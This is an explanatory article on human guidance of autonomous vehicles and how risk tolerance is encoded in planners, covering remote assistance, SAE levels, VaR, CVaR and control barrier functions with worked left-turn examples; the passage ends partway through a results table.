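# Human-in-the-loop guidance for autonomous vehicles and the balance between safety and performance

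## What run-time guidance is and what it trades

Human-in-the-loop guidance for an autonomous vehicle is input from a person that changes what the vehicle does while it drives. The person may be a passenger, a driver or a remote helper, and the input can range from a preference for gentle driving to a turn of the steering wheel. Part of the demand for guidance comes from the limits of the technology. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to expect current systems to handle every traffic situation that human drivers manage. Demand also comes from people wanting different things from a ride. In both cases, an input that gets the vehicle moving sooner may do so by accepting a little more risk of harm, some of it to people outside the vehicle who had no say.

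In a country that drives on the right, an autonomous car is waiting at a junction to make an unprotected left turn. It has no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic, so it needs a gap to cross the oncoming lane. A delivery van on the far side hides part of the road, and the car's software cannot tell whether the van is parked or about to pull out.

If the car is a robotaxi, its passenger might be able to choose a more assertive driving style, which could let the car go in a shorter gap. A remote helper could look through the car's cameras and report that the van is parked, or recommend driving straight on instead of turning. In a private car with driver assistance, the supervising driver can intervene more bluntly with the accelerator, brake or steering wheel. Any of these people can change when the car crosses, but they act on different parts of the system.

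### Where human input enters the driving loop

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human at the controls. It repeats a loop of steps many times a second, and *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual order. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a picture of the surrounding objects, and prediction software estimates where each object will go. A planner then computes the vehicle's path and speed, and a control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Shi and colleagues divide planning into three modules, which pick a manoeuvre such as waiting or overtaking, draw a collision-free path for it, and add the speed along that path.

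At the left turn, the loop detects the oncoming cars, estimates when each will reach the junction, decides whether to wait or go, and then either holds the brake or makes the turn. It repeats these steps a moment later with new data, so a decision to wait lasts only until the next pass. People can intervene at several points.

| Input | Where it enters | Example at the left turn | What the vehicle still does |
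|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Sensing or prediction | "The van is parked" | Plans and drives |
| Goal | Choice of route or manoeuvre | "Go straight on instead" | Finds a path, picks the moment |
| Style setting | The planner's limits and priorities | Accept shorter gaps | Judges each gap and drives |
| Path suggestion | Path planning | A wider arc around a stalled car | Checks the path, sets the speed |
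| Direct control | Steering, throttle and brake | The driver turns the wheel | Little, or a safety check |

How much a vehicle must do for itself depends on where the remote helper steps in. The lightest intervention in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) is perception modification, in which the helper draws a polygon around an object that the vehicle has wrongly treated as an obstacle, and the software reclassifies the area as free space. In interactive path planning, the software generates many feasible paths, groups similar ones and offers the helper the best of each group to choose from. In waypoint guidance, the helper clicks points on a map or camera image, and software joins them into a path and sends it to the vehicle. The vehicle tries to follow the path but may deviate in response to what its sensors detect. In trajectory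 guidance, the helper supplies both path and speed, and the vehicle only follows them. In direct control, the helper operates a steering wheel and pedals over a mobile network.

Human input late in the control loop is attractive because it can replace more of the software that has failed. A remote helper with a steering wheel doesn't need the vehicle's perception or planner to work, but is very sensitive to network delay and sees the street only through transmitted sensor data. Guidance by waypoints tolerates delay much better, though Majstorović and colleagues note that it may lead to stop-and-go driving. In experiments with a prototype taxi, *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) found that planning a path before setting off took extra time, but that in some scenarios the drive could still be faster than with direct control.

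The table is not a scale of rising danger, because a wrong fact about the van at the left turn could do as much damage as clumsy steering. If a remote helper marks an area as drivable where the vehicle had detected an object, the vehicle may ignore the object. Shi and colleagues warn that its collision avoidance can no longer be relied on there, and they call for continuous human monitoring in that case.

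Some systems lack such clear entry points. Tandon and colleagues note that end-to-end designs, in which one trained model does much of the processing between sensors and steering, are beginning to replace separate modules. Such a model may have no explicit object list for a helper to correct, and a designer who wants it to accept facts or style settings has to build an input for them.

### Guidance now and training later

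Some human input does not affect the current drive. When a passenger gives a trip two stars for harsh braking, engineers may use the rating to train a later version of the software. A single action can also both guide the car at run time and supply training data. Fridman (2019), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes a prototype car in which the driver and the machine passed control back and forth by voice command and by force on the steering wheel. This was run-time guidance, but whenever the human was steering, the car also recorded the steering as training data for its driving network.

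An error in training data can spread to every car that receives the update, but engineers can test the update before they release it. Run-time guidance takes effect at once, before anyone can test it, though a mistake usually affects only one vehicle.

Stored preferences fall between the two. Fridman's prototype learned from its driver how to rank candidate trajectories, so the car came to drive more like that person. The ranking is learned from past drives, but once it is in the planner, it affects the next left turn as any other style setting would.

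### Who must be ready to act

What a person's input has to accomplish depends on whether the vehicle relies on that person. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) helps distinguish these cases with six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly, according to the SAE chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). At Level 3, the system does all the driving while engaged, but the person in the seat must respond in time when it requests help. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the vehicle needs to be ready to respond. A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions for which engineers built it. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated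 driving systems, so the supervising driver at the left turn is, strictly, using a driver-assistance feature.

The level applies to whichever feature is running, and one car may offer features at several levels. The standard also assigns roles according to the feature's design, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

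That last rule is more useful to lawyers than to anyone predicting behaviour. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, object that the levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities from moment to moment, and Fridman would replace all six with two categories, shared and full autonomy. The levels do establish whether the design must keep the vehicle safe when a human fails to respond. A Level 2 system depends on the supervising driver as the last safeguard, whereas a Level 4 vehicle must be able to look after itself if a remote helper doesn't answer.

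### Takeover, remote help and stopping

In a takeover, a human takes control from the automated system. A driver may start one unprompted, or the system may request one.

The SAE standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant human responds to some event by sending information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the human steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Both can use the same equipment. Shi and colleagues propose classifying input by where the vehicle processes it. Input is assistance if it goes to sensing or planning, and driving if it goes to the controllers or actuators. In their example, a remote helper turns a steering wheel to show that they would steer around an object. This is assistance if the software only treats the gesture as an answer to a question about the object.

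The test gives sensible answers in close cases. Clicked waypoints count as assistance when the vehicle replans around them, and a trajectory that it must follow strictly counts as remote driving, which matches the grouping in Majstorović and colleagues. The test also fits Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), in which the robotaxi company says its helpers give advice that the vehicle can use or reject. The safety researcher Koopman is not persuaded. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he regards these helpers as drivers "in a very real sense", though short of full remote control, and says that the label affects what qualifications they need. Both positions can be right, because the test identifies who does the driving, and a person who does none of it may still make the judgement on which safety depends.

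Regulators have not settled the vocabulary either. European Union rules allow a "remote intervention operator" but do not permit that person to drive the vehicle, according to a summary by DGITM (2024), a French transport directorate. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal for the next version, notes that the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination.

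When a trip cannot continue, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the state's testing rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk may not be minimal, since a car that stops halfway through a left turn blocks the oncoming lane. In Austin, Texas, Tandon and colleagues report, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew. A police officer had to get in and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Because the car hit nobody, the stop would count as a success in a tally of its collisions.

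### What to measure

Claims about safety therefore depend on what the evaluator counts. Halin and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of adverse outcomes such as collisions, traffic violations and near misses. People care most about collisions, but these are rare, and a test may need an enormous number of miles to show a difference between two versions of a planner. Engineers therefore also measure how close the vehicle came to a collision, in distance or in time. At the left turn, the time measure is the interval between the turning car leaving the shared patch of road and the oncoming car reaching it. A near miss is then an interval below some threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the ranking of two systems.

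Performance is how well the vehicle does its job, apart from safety. For a taxi, the obvious measures are travel time and progress along the route. Comfort can be measured by quantities such as peak acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For an off-road robot, following a planned path accurately may matter more than any of these.

Safety and performance conflict because a larger safety margin takes more time. A planner that requires longer gaps in traffic keeps more clearance but waits longer. Driving faster saves time but increases the braking distance. At a constant deceleration *a*, a vehicle travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

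However, correcting some driving behaviours improves both safety and performance. A car that starts to turn and then hesitates in the oncoming lane is slower and in more danger, and needless hard braking is uncomfortable and risks a rear-end collision.

Better sensing and prediction can more generally improve both safety and performance. Suppose the planner turns only when it estimates the probability of a conflict to be below a fixed bound. If its forecast of the oncoming car's arrival is imprecise, it must allow for an early arrival and will refuse many safe gaps. Other forecast errors will lead it into unsafe ones. A more accurate forecast reduces both mistakes, so the car can wait less and collide less often under the same bound. This shifts the vehicle's whole trade-off curve, which is the set of paired safety and performance results that one setting can produce while everything else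 stays fixed. Changing the setting only moves the vehicle along that curve. The fleet company still decides how to use the gain, and it could use all of it to shorten waits and leave the collision rate unchanged. A predictor that reports a narrower range of arrival times without being right more often will only make the planner turn more readily.

### Three meanings of risk tolerance

Passengers, engineers and regulators can mean different things by a vehicle's "risk tolerance". For a passenger, it is the amount of danger they would accept to arrive sooner, which may vary with how late they are and whether a child is in the car. For an engineer, it is a number in the software, such as the highest estimated probability of collision at which the planner will still make a turn. A regulator may care only about the injuries and near misses that the fleet causes on real roads.

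What a passenger wants, the setting they choose and the level of risk the car accepts can all differ. A late passenger may pick "assertive" to get brisk acceleration on an empty street, but the setting also shortens the gaps the car accepts at junctions. Few people could say what collision probability they had in mind, so someone at the company has to translate the word into a number, which is a safety decision.

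The number can also be a poor measure of harm because it limits only the estimated risk. If the predictor overlooks speeding motorcycles, a nominal one-in-a-million risk could be one in ten thousand. Exposure matters as well, since a car that makes twice as many left turns at the same risk per turn will cause about twice the expected harm. In cars that need supervision, harm also depends on the driver's response. Halin and colleagues observe that automation can relieve drivers so thoroughly that they disengage from the driving task. A more cautious setting could therefore add to harm if it leads the driver to look away. Two companies that both advertise a bound of one in a million have not promised equal safety unless their estimates are equally accurate and cover the same events.

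## Turning risk tolerance into a planner setting

A company that offers passengers an "assertive" driving style has to choose which planner parameter to adjust for it. It could change the weight the planner gives to risk, the highest collision probability it accepts, the share of worst outcomes it averages over, or how fast the car may use up its safety margin. Two settings that sound equally cautious can still produce different behavior, with the same car going at a gap in traffic under one and waiting under the other.

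Suppose the planner samples 100 equally likely futures for making the left turn now and assigns each a cost. In 97 of them, the turn goes smoothly and the cost is 0. In two, a car has to brake hard and the cost is 10. In one, there is a collision and the cost is 100. Waiting for the next gap always has a cost of 8.

The mean cost of going is (97 × 0 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 100) / 100 = 1.2. This is far below the cost of waiting, which is 8, so a planner that minimises the mean goes. These costs keep the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic, since they make a collision only 12.5 times as bad as a wait. If the company set the cost of a collision above 780, the mean cost of going would exceed 8 and the planner would wait, even without a risk setting. The choice of costs therefore already reflects a risk tolerance. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose stating all costs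 in money, so that the measured risk becomes the deposit an owner should set aside before sending the robot out.

They also reject summarising the costs by either the average or the worst case alone. A plan can have an acceptable average cost and still occasionally end in a crash. A planner that looks only at the worst case "would never leave the garage", because almost any gap has some possible future with a collision in it. A risk setting is a way to choose a point between these extremes.

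### A weight on risk

The simplest encoding adds a penalty to the mean:

score = mean cost + λ × risk

The planner picks the action with the lowest score, and a larger λ makes it more cautious. Sharma, Toubeh and colleagues (2020) used this form in *Risk-Aware Planning and Assignment for Ground Vehicles* to plan routes for ground robots from aerial photographs. Their risk term was the variance of the image-recognition network's prediction for each pixel, so the routes tended to avoid ground the network could not identify with confidence.

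At the left turn, the variance of the cost of going is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, or 102 − 1.44 = 100.56. Going scores 1.2 + 100.56λ, and waiting scores 8 because its cost is certain. The planner switches to waiting when λ exceeds about 0.068, a threshold that would be hard to guess. The threshold also depends on the units. If an engineer expresses the same costs in units a tenth of the size, the cost values grow tenfold, the variance grows a hundredfold, and the threshold falls to about 0.0068.

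Worse, variance penalises unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but with λ = 1 it scores 3.75 against the second's 3.44, so the planner picks the second.

A designer can keep the weight λ but replace the variance with the average of the worst predicted outcomes. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) scores each velocity command for a mobile robot by its average progress minus λ times this average. The score no longer penalizes better-than-average outcomes, but the designer must still set both λ and the share of outcomes that counts as worst.

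### Chance constraints and value at risk

A chance constraint puts a ceiling on a probability:

P(collision) ≤ δ

The planner discards every action that breaks the bound and takes the remaining action with the lowest penalty. One of the 100 futures ends in a collision, so the estimated probability is 1%. Under a bound of 2%, the planner can choose between going and waiting, and the car goes because the penalty is 1.2 for going and 8 for waiting. If the bound is 0.5%, the car has to wait.

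With only 100 samples, however, the planner cannot distinguish a collision probability of 0.5% from one of 1%. The 0.5% bound means that no sampled future may contain a collision. If the true probability is 1%, a fresh set of 100 futures will contain no collision about 37% of the time, and the car will go. If the planner draws a new, independent set on every pass and turns at the first collision-free one, it has about a 90% chance of going within five passes, or a quarter of a second at 20 passes a second. To reduce this risk, the designer can draw more futures or require several collision-free sets in a row. A bound of one in a million would need millions of samples or a formula for the tail of the distribution.

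Value at risk (VaR) expresses the same limit as a cost. VaR at β is the smallest cost *z* for which P(cost ≤ *z*) is at least β. At β = 0.95, it is the 95th of the 100 costs when sorted from lowest to highest, which is 0. The planner compares 0 with 8 and goes. VaR stays at 0 up to β = 0.97, then jumps to 10, and jumps again to 100 above β = 0.99.

Requiring VaR at β to be at most *z* is the same as requiring P(cost > *z*) to be at most 1 − β. With *z* = 10, only a collision exceeds the limit. The 2% bound then corresponds to VaR at 0.98, which is 10 and meets the limit. The 0.5% bound corresponds to VaR at 0.995, which is 100 and exceeds it.

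Neither form accounts for how bad the outcomes beyond the limit are. If the cost of the collision rose from 100 to a million, VaR at level 0.95 would still be zero. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a robot that minimises VaR at β = 0.7 accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion to save 0.01 in a more ordinary outcome. They consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not where outcomes vary in severity. Collisions vary in severity, so a designer who uses a chance constraint might set separate bounds for a scrape and for hitting a pedestrian. Each bound also covers only one decision, so capping the risk of a whole trip requires a risk budget that the car uses up as it drives.

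### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst 1 − β share of futures. At β = 0.95 these are the worst five, with costs of 100, 10, 10, 0 and 0, which average 24. Since 24 is more than 8, the car waits.

| β | Futures averaged | Sum of their costs | CVaR of going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | Go |
| 0.80 | 20 | 120 | 6 | Go |
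| 0.85 | 15 | 120 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 5 | 120 | 24 | Wait |
| 0.98 | 2 | 110 | 55 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 100 | Wait |

As long as the average includes all three bad futures, CVaR is 1.2 / (1 − β). Setting this equal to 8 gives 1 − β = 0.15, so the choice changes at β = 0.85. Unlike VaR, CVaR responds to severity. If the collision cost were 200 instead of 100, the choice would change at β = 0.725.

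Planners often compute CVaR from a formula that needs no sorting:

CVaR at β = the minimum over *z* of [*z* + mean of max(cost − *z*, 0) / (1 − β)]

At β = 0.95, *z* = 0 gives 1.2 / 0.05 = 24, and *z* = 10 gives 10 + 0.9 / 0.05 = 28. The minimum is 24, at *z* = 0, which is the VaR. The formula suits standard optimisation software because it becomes a set of linear conditions when the futures are sampled.

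Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that a limit on CVaR also enforces the matching chance constraint, because CVaR is never below VaR. Using the CVaR limit instead makes the car more cautious than the chance constraint requires. At the left turn, a chance constraint with a cost limit of 10 and a 2% bound lets the car go, but CVaR at 0.98 is 55, so a CVaR limit of 10 would hold it back.

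*DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts some of that caution in order to rely less on the predicted probabilities. Its controller records how far the vehicle's real motion departs from its model, then requires the chance constraint to hold for every probability distribution close enough to those records. The paper turns this requirement into CVaR-like conditions that software can solve in real time. On a 1:5-scale vehicle, the controller steered around obstacles that the same design could not avoid without this protection.

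CVaR can be interpreted in a similar way. It is the highest mean cost possible when each future's predicted probability can be multiplied by up to 1 / (1 − β) and the probabilities still sum to 1. At β = 0.95 the maximum factor is 20. The probability of a collision rises from 1% to 20% and that of hard braking from 2% to 40%, which leaves 40% for smooth turns, so the mean cost is 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 24. This setting therefore protects against a predictor that understates the probability of a danger by a factor of up to 20. It does not protect against a danger to which the predictor assigns zero probability, because multiplying that probability by 20 still gives zero.

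The method also works without a list of detected objects, so end-to-end driving models can use it. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes an end-to-end model that proposes several trajectories and generates a range of long-term outcomes for each. It ranks the trajectories by a score that combines the mean outcome, the average of the worst outcomes and the variation between predicted futures.

A CVaR limit can give inconsistent decisions when the car replans. Suppose the company accepts any plan whose CVaR at β = 0.5 is at most 40, and the car is about to learn, with even odds, whether the van is parked. If the van is parked, the plan has a 20% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise has no cost, so its CVaR is 40. If the van pulls out, the car takes a detour with a cost of 40. The plan is acceptable in either case. Before the car knows which case it is in, however, the worst half of the outcomes is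 made up of a 10% chance of a cost of 100 and a 40% chance of a cost of 40. These average 52, so the plan is rejected. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one time step at a time, working backwards from the end of the plan. This restores consistency, but they concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### How MARC uses a risk level

*MARC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a user-set CVaR level in a contingency planner. A contingency plan has a shared first part and a separate continuation for each way the traffic may develop. At the left turn, the car might creep forward and then either finish the turn or stop short, depending on what the oncoming driver does.

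MARC considers a set of manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane, changing lane or yielding. For each one, it simulates how nearby vehicles might behave, keeps the scenarios that could become dangerous and joins them into a tree. The tree branches at the last moment when the car would still be in nearly the same state in every scenario, because late branching gives the car more time to react smoothly. MARC then looks for controls that minimise

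cost of the shared part + sum over branches of [*p* × *q* × safety cost + other costs]

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a branch and *q* is a risk weight. The weights make the total as large as possible, provided that no *q* exceeds 1 / (1 − β) and the products *p* × *q* add up to 1. This reweighting turned 1.2 into 24 at the left turn.

The software alternates between two easier problems. It holds the weights fixed while it improves the controls through a series of simplified approximations, then holds the controls fixed while it finds the weights by linear programming. At β = 0 every weight is 1 and the planner uses the predicted probabilities. As β rises, the dangerous branches count for more, which also changes the shared part of the plan, so the car might creep forward more slowly. The risk weights don't apply to the comfort and progress costs. When the search ends, MARC compares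 the manoeuvres and picks one. The whole process ran 20 times a second on a desktop computer.

Li and colleagues compared MARC with an earlier planner, EPSILON, in simulation. When another car cut in without yielding, MARC finished the test in 12.6 seconds and EPSILON in 19.9. On a busy highway, MARC took about as long as EPSILON (53.1 and 54.5 seconds), but its strongest acceleration or braking was 1.09 m/s², compared with 2.78 m/s² for EPSILON. Because these tests compare whole systems, the effect of the risk weights can only be isolated in an additional test, which adds the parts one by one and runs the cut-in scenario 100 times for each version.

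| Planner | Average hardest braking (m/s²) | Average closest distance (m) | Runs without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branching | 3.48 | 1.37 | 83% |
| Fixed branching time | 2.52 | 2.53 | 93% |
| Adaptive branching time | 1.63 | 3.45 | 96% |
| Adaptive branching time and risk weights | 1.14 | 4.12 | 100% |

Most of the gain came from planning for several futures. Adding the risk weights reduced collisions from four to zero, but with 100 runs per version that difference could be chance, and zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%. The gains in distance and smoothness are more convincing because they continue a steady trend. The test did not measure travel time, so it cannot show how much the extra caution slowed the vehicle. The results also do not show what happens as β varies, which a company would need to know before offering it as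 a setting.

### One symbol, opposite meanings

Papers differ on whether a high or low CVaR level is cautious, so a level taken from a paper should be checked before use. Li and colleagues write α for the level called β here, so values near 1 are cautious. Sharma and colleagues, Majumdar and Pavone, Han and Zhu, and *RiSE-Drive* use α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so values near 0 are cautious. Akella and colleagues use β for the tail share.

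A mix-up would be hard to notice, because the same numbers are valid under both readings and the software gives no error message. If an engineer enters 0.95 to mean the worst 5% and the software averages the worst 95%, the cost of going comes out as 120 / 95, or about 1.3, instead of 24, and the car goes when it should wait. Both readings can even appear in a single paper. *MARC* limits the weights to 1 / (1 − α) in its definition of CVaR but to 1 / α in its planning formula, and only the definition fits its description of α near 1 as risk-averse. An engineer can quickly test the software by entering the left-turn costs and checking that the cautious end of the scale returns 100.

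Some planners also measure a benefit, so the worst outcomes have the lowest values. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) takes the clearance between vehicles in each predicted future and averages the smallest values. Averaging the largest values instead would score a trajectory by its best predicted futures.

### The rate in a control barrier function

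Unlike the encodings so far, which compare predicted outcomes, a control barrier function limits what the vehicle may do at each moment. The designer defines a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, *h* could be the gap minus a required safe distance.

To keep *h* from becoming negative, a designer could forbid it ever to fall, but then the car could never approach anything. A rule that acts only when *h* reaches zero has the opposite problem. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, warn that such rules produce abrupt control that may switch rapidly back and forth. They let the margin shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. In its simplest form, with the rate written as κ, the condition is

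d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ*h*

The condition d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ*h* keeps the vehicle safe. Rearranging it gives d*h*/d*t* + κ*h* ≥ 0. Multiplying by e^(κ*t*), which is always positive, turns the left side into the rate of change of *h* × e^(κ*t*). That product therefore never falls below its starting value *h*(0), so *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) × e^(−κ*t*). If the margin *h* starts positive, it may shrink towards zero but never reaches it.

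Suppose the car has a gap of *h* = 20 m beyond the safe distance and the software can command speed directly. Since *h* shrinks at the closing speed, that speed may not exceed κ*h*, which is 10 m/s for κ = 0.5 per second and 20 m/s for κ = 1. When *h* has fallen to 10 m, the limits are 5 and 10 m/s. A larger κ lets the car approach faster and slow down later, and in theory both values are equally safe. Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, treat the rate as a way to make a controller more or less conservative without giving up safety.

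The assumption about speed is essential. With a 20 m margin, a car that follows the limit exactly has to brake at κ²*h*, which is 5 m/s² for κ = 0.5 but 20 m/s² for κ = 1, about twice what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. If the brakes deliver 8 m/s², a car closing at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop and would overrun that margin. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a similar braking example to show that a robot can be clear of an obstacle but already unable to avoid it. Subtracting the braking distance from the gap when defining *h* fixes this problem. It also makes the condition usable in a real car, where braking changes speed gradually and so doesn't immediately affect how fast the gap is closing.

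### Safety filters and slack

A safety filter applies the barrier condition to commands from elsewhere. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* lists a planner, a learned policy and a human operator as possible sources. The filter takes the proposed command *u*₀ and solves a small optimisation problem:

choose *u* to minimise (*u* − *u*₀)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ*h* and the vehicle's physical limits

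The filter passes the proposed command through unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise returns the nearest command that does. With the 20 m margin and a requested closing speed of 15 m/s, the filter returns 10 m/s for κ = 0.5 and leaves the request unchanged for κ = 1. For many vehicle models the condition is linear in the command, so finding the nearest command is a quadratic programme, which computers can solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues cite related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale cars.

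Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. Suppose the car is closing at 15 m/s when the stopped vehicle comes into view, and the brakes can slow it only to 13 m/s by the next control step. With κ = 0.5 the limit is 10 m/s, so the problem has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, attribute such failures to conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits. Parwana and Panagou add that several safety conditions can conflict with one another even without actuator limits.

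A common remedy is a slack variable δ, which lets the filter break the condition at a price:

minimise (*u* − *u*₀)² + ρδ², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ*h* − δ and the physical limits

In the example, the filter now brakes to 13 m/s with a slack of 3 m/s, which is better than returning no command. But the proof that *h* stays positive holds only while the slack is zero. With this squared penalty, the filter also uses some slack even when none is needed. If the brakes could reach 10 m/s at once, the filter would still return 10.05 m/s with ρ = 100, and 12.5 m/s with ρ = 1. The penalty weight ρ is therefore also a risk setting, though it is easy to overlook. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns barrier functions from recorded data with the actuator limits included, and the slack stayed close to zero in its experiments.

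A controller can use slack without loosening the safety conditions on the final command. Ames and colleagues relax only the performance target, so their adaptive cruise control may miss the driver's chosen speed but must keep a safe distance. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses slack only to find a candidate command, then checks it against the exact conditions. If the candidate fails, the filter switches to a backup command that its designers have proved will pass.

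### Choosing an encoding

| Encoding | Explaining it to an operator | Computing cost | Rare severe outcomes | Dependence on predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on risk | Hard, because λ has no everyday meaning | Low once the risk is known | Depends on the risk term | Changes the score gradually |
| Chance constraint or VaR | Easy: "at most 1 in 1,000" | High for very small bounds | Counts them but ignores severity | High, because a small error can flip the choice |
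| CVaR | Moderate: "the average of the worst 5%" | Low once the futures are sampled | Counts frequency and severity | Allows for understated dangers, not missing ones |
| Barrier rate κ | Fairly easy: "how fast the car may close in" | Low | Excludes every unsafe state, however unlikely | None, but relies on accurate positions and vehicle model |

None of these numbers is a good passenger control by itself. A chance constraint is the easiest to put into words, but few passengers have a probability in mind. The barrier rate's advantage is that passengers can feel its effect as earlier or later braking. CVaR is the strongest choice for comparing manoeuvres because it accounts for severity and allows for some error in the forecast. But a poor cost table makes those comparisons unreliable, so a company should decide what value the table gives a collision before it lets anyone adjust β.

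A designer can also combine encodings, and the best evidence for doing so comes from Han and Zhu. They simulated a small robot passing through gaps that moving obstacles were about to close, with 60 runs for each method. Their full system, which chose commands by CVaR and passed them through a fixed safety filter, reached the goal every time. Replacing CVaR with the mean risk led to one collision. Removing the filter led to 28 collisions and 21 timeouts, and a barrier-based controller without the sampled futures collided 55 times. In these tests, having both the sampled futures and a filter mattered much more than using CVaR instead of the mean.

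The full system was slow, taking about 0.54 seconds per decision, in which time an oncoming car at 15 m/s travels 8 m. Scoring by CVaR did not cause the delay, since the version that scored by the mean and a CVaR version with a simpler predictor both took about 0.43 seconds. Han and Zhu also built these tests around the failure their method targets. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark for robots among moving obstacles, well-tuned conventional planners still succeeded more often than their method.

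## Measuring what a change in risk tolerance does

An encoding gives a company a number to adjust, but the company cannot tell from the number alone how the vehicle will drive. Tightening a risk bound from 1% to 0.1% might delay passengers by half a second per junction, or it might leave the car waiting until the road is empty. To find out, someone has to run the vehicle at several values and record safety and performance at each. These pairs form the trade-off curve.

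### Drawing a trade-off curve

The procedure is a controlled experiment:

1. Fix the scenarios, the software and the computer that runs it. Define a collision, a near miss and a completed trip before the first run.
2. Vary one setting, from a value at which the vehicle hardly moves to one at which the setting no longer restrains the planner.
3. Run every scenario many times at each value. Reuse the same random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates chance events, so that every value starts from the same traffic.
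4. Report safety and performance together at each value, with the uncertainty of both.
5. Choose a value and test it again on fresh runs.
6. Repeat the sweep with worse predictions.

The performance results must include trips the vehicle fails to finish, because a vehicle can avoid collisions by staying parked.

Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps in *DR2-MPPI*. Their planner keeps extra clearance from other vehicles to allow for errors in its forecasts, and the setting controls how much. In simulation, a vehicle 0.8 m long drove through a roundabout among others that followed recorded paths. The planner received new observations only every 0.4 seconds and relied on old forecasts in between. With 100 runs at each value, the collision rate went up and down at small clearances before it began to fall. An engineer who tried only two small values might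 have concluded that extra clearance causes collisions.

Beklaryan and colleagues then marked the smallest value at which the upper 95% confidence limit on the collision rate was below 5%. This target is demanding for 100 runs, because a single collision raises the limit to about 5.4%. They chose a slightly more cautious value, equivalent to 1.88 m of clearance, and ran 100 new tests without a collision. They did not repeat the sweep with better or worse forecasts.

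The fresh runs check whether the chosen value only looked safe by chance. Suppose an engineer tests ten values for 100 runs each, and all ten have a true collision rate of 1%. Each value has a 37% chance of showing no collisions, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. The engineer would probably pick that value, although it is no safer than the rest.

### A left turn under different risk bounds

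*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) gives an early and clear example from the CARLA driving simulator, in which a car had to make an unprotected left turn while another approached from the opposite side. The oncoming car chose at random between driving on and slowing down to yield. At each step the turning car could wait or go, and waiting carried a higher penalty. Its risk setting was a chance constraint, which limited the probability of a near collision within the planning horizon.

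The probability came from software that estimated the other driver's intent. Several people had driven the oncoming car 100 times with a steering wheel and pedals, and the software had used their drives to calculate a typical path and spread for each manoeuvre. During a test, it compared the car's latest positions with these patterns and updated the probability of each manoeuvre. It identified the correct manoeuvre 96% of the time.

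Huang and colleagues compared their planner with three simpler ones. An optimistic planner assumed the other car would always yield, a cautious one treated yielding and not yielding as equally likely, and a third turned whenever the other car braked hard enough. The researchers also tested a lane change among three slower cars. They ran each planner 1,000 times per manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre | Planner | Runs without collision | Average time (s) |
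|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Optimistic | 56.8% | 4.80 |
| Left turn | Reacts to braking | 82.1% | 8.87 |
| Left turn | Risk bound 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 |
| Left turn | Cautious | 100% | 9.60 |
| Lane change | Optimistic | 28.6% | 19.20 |
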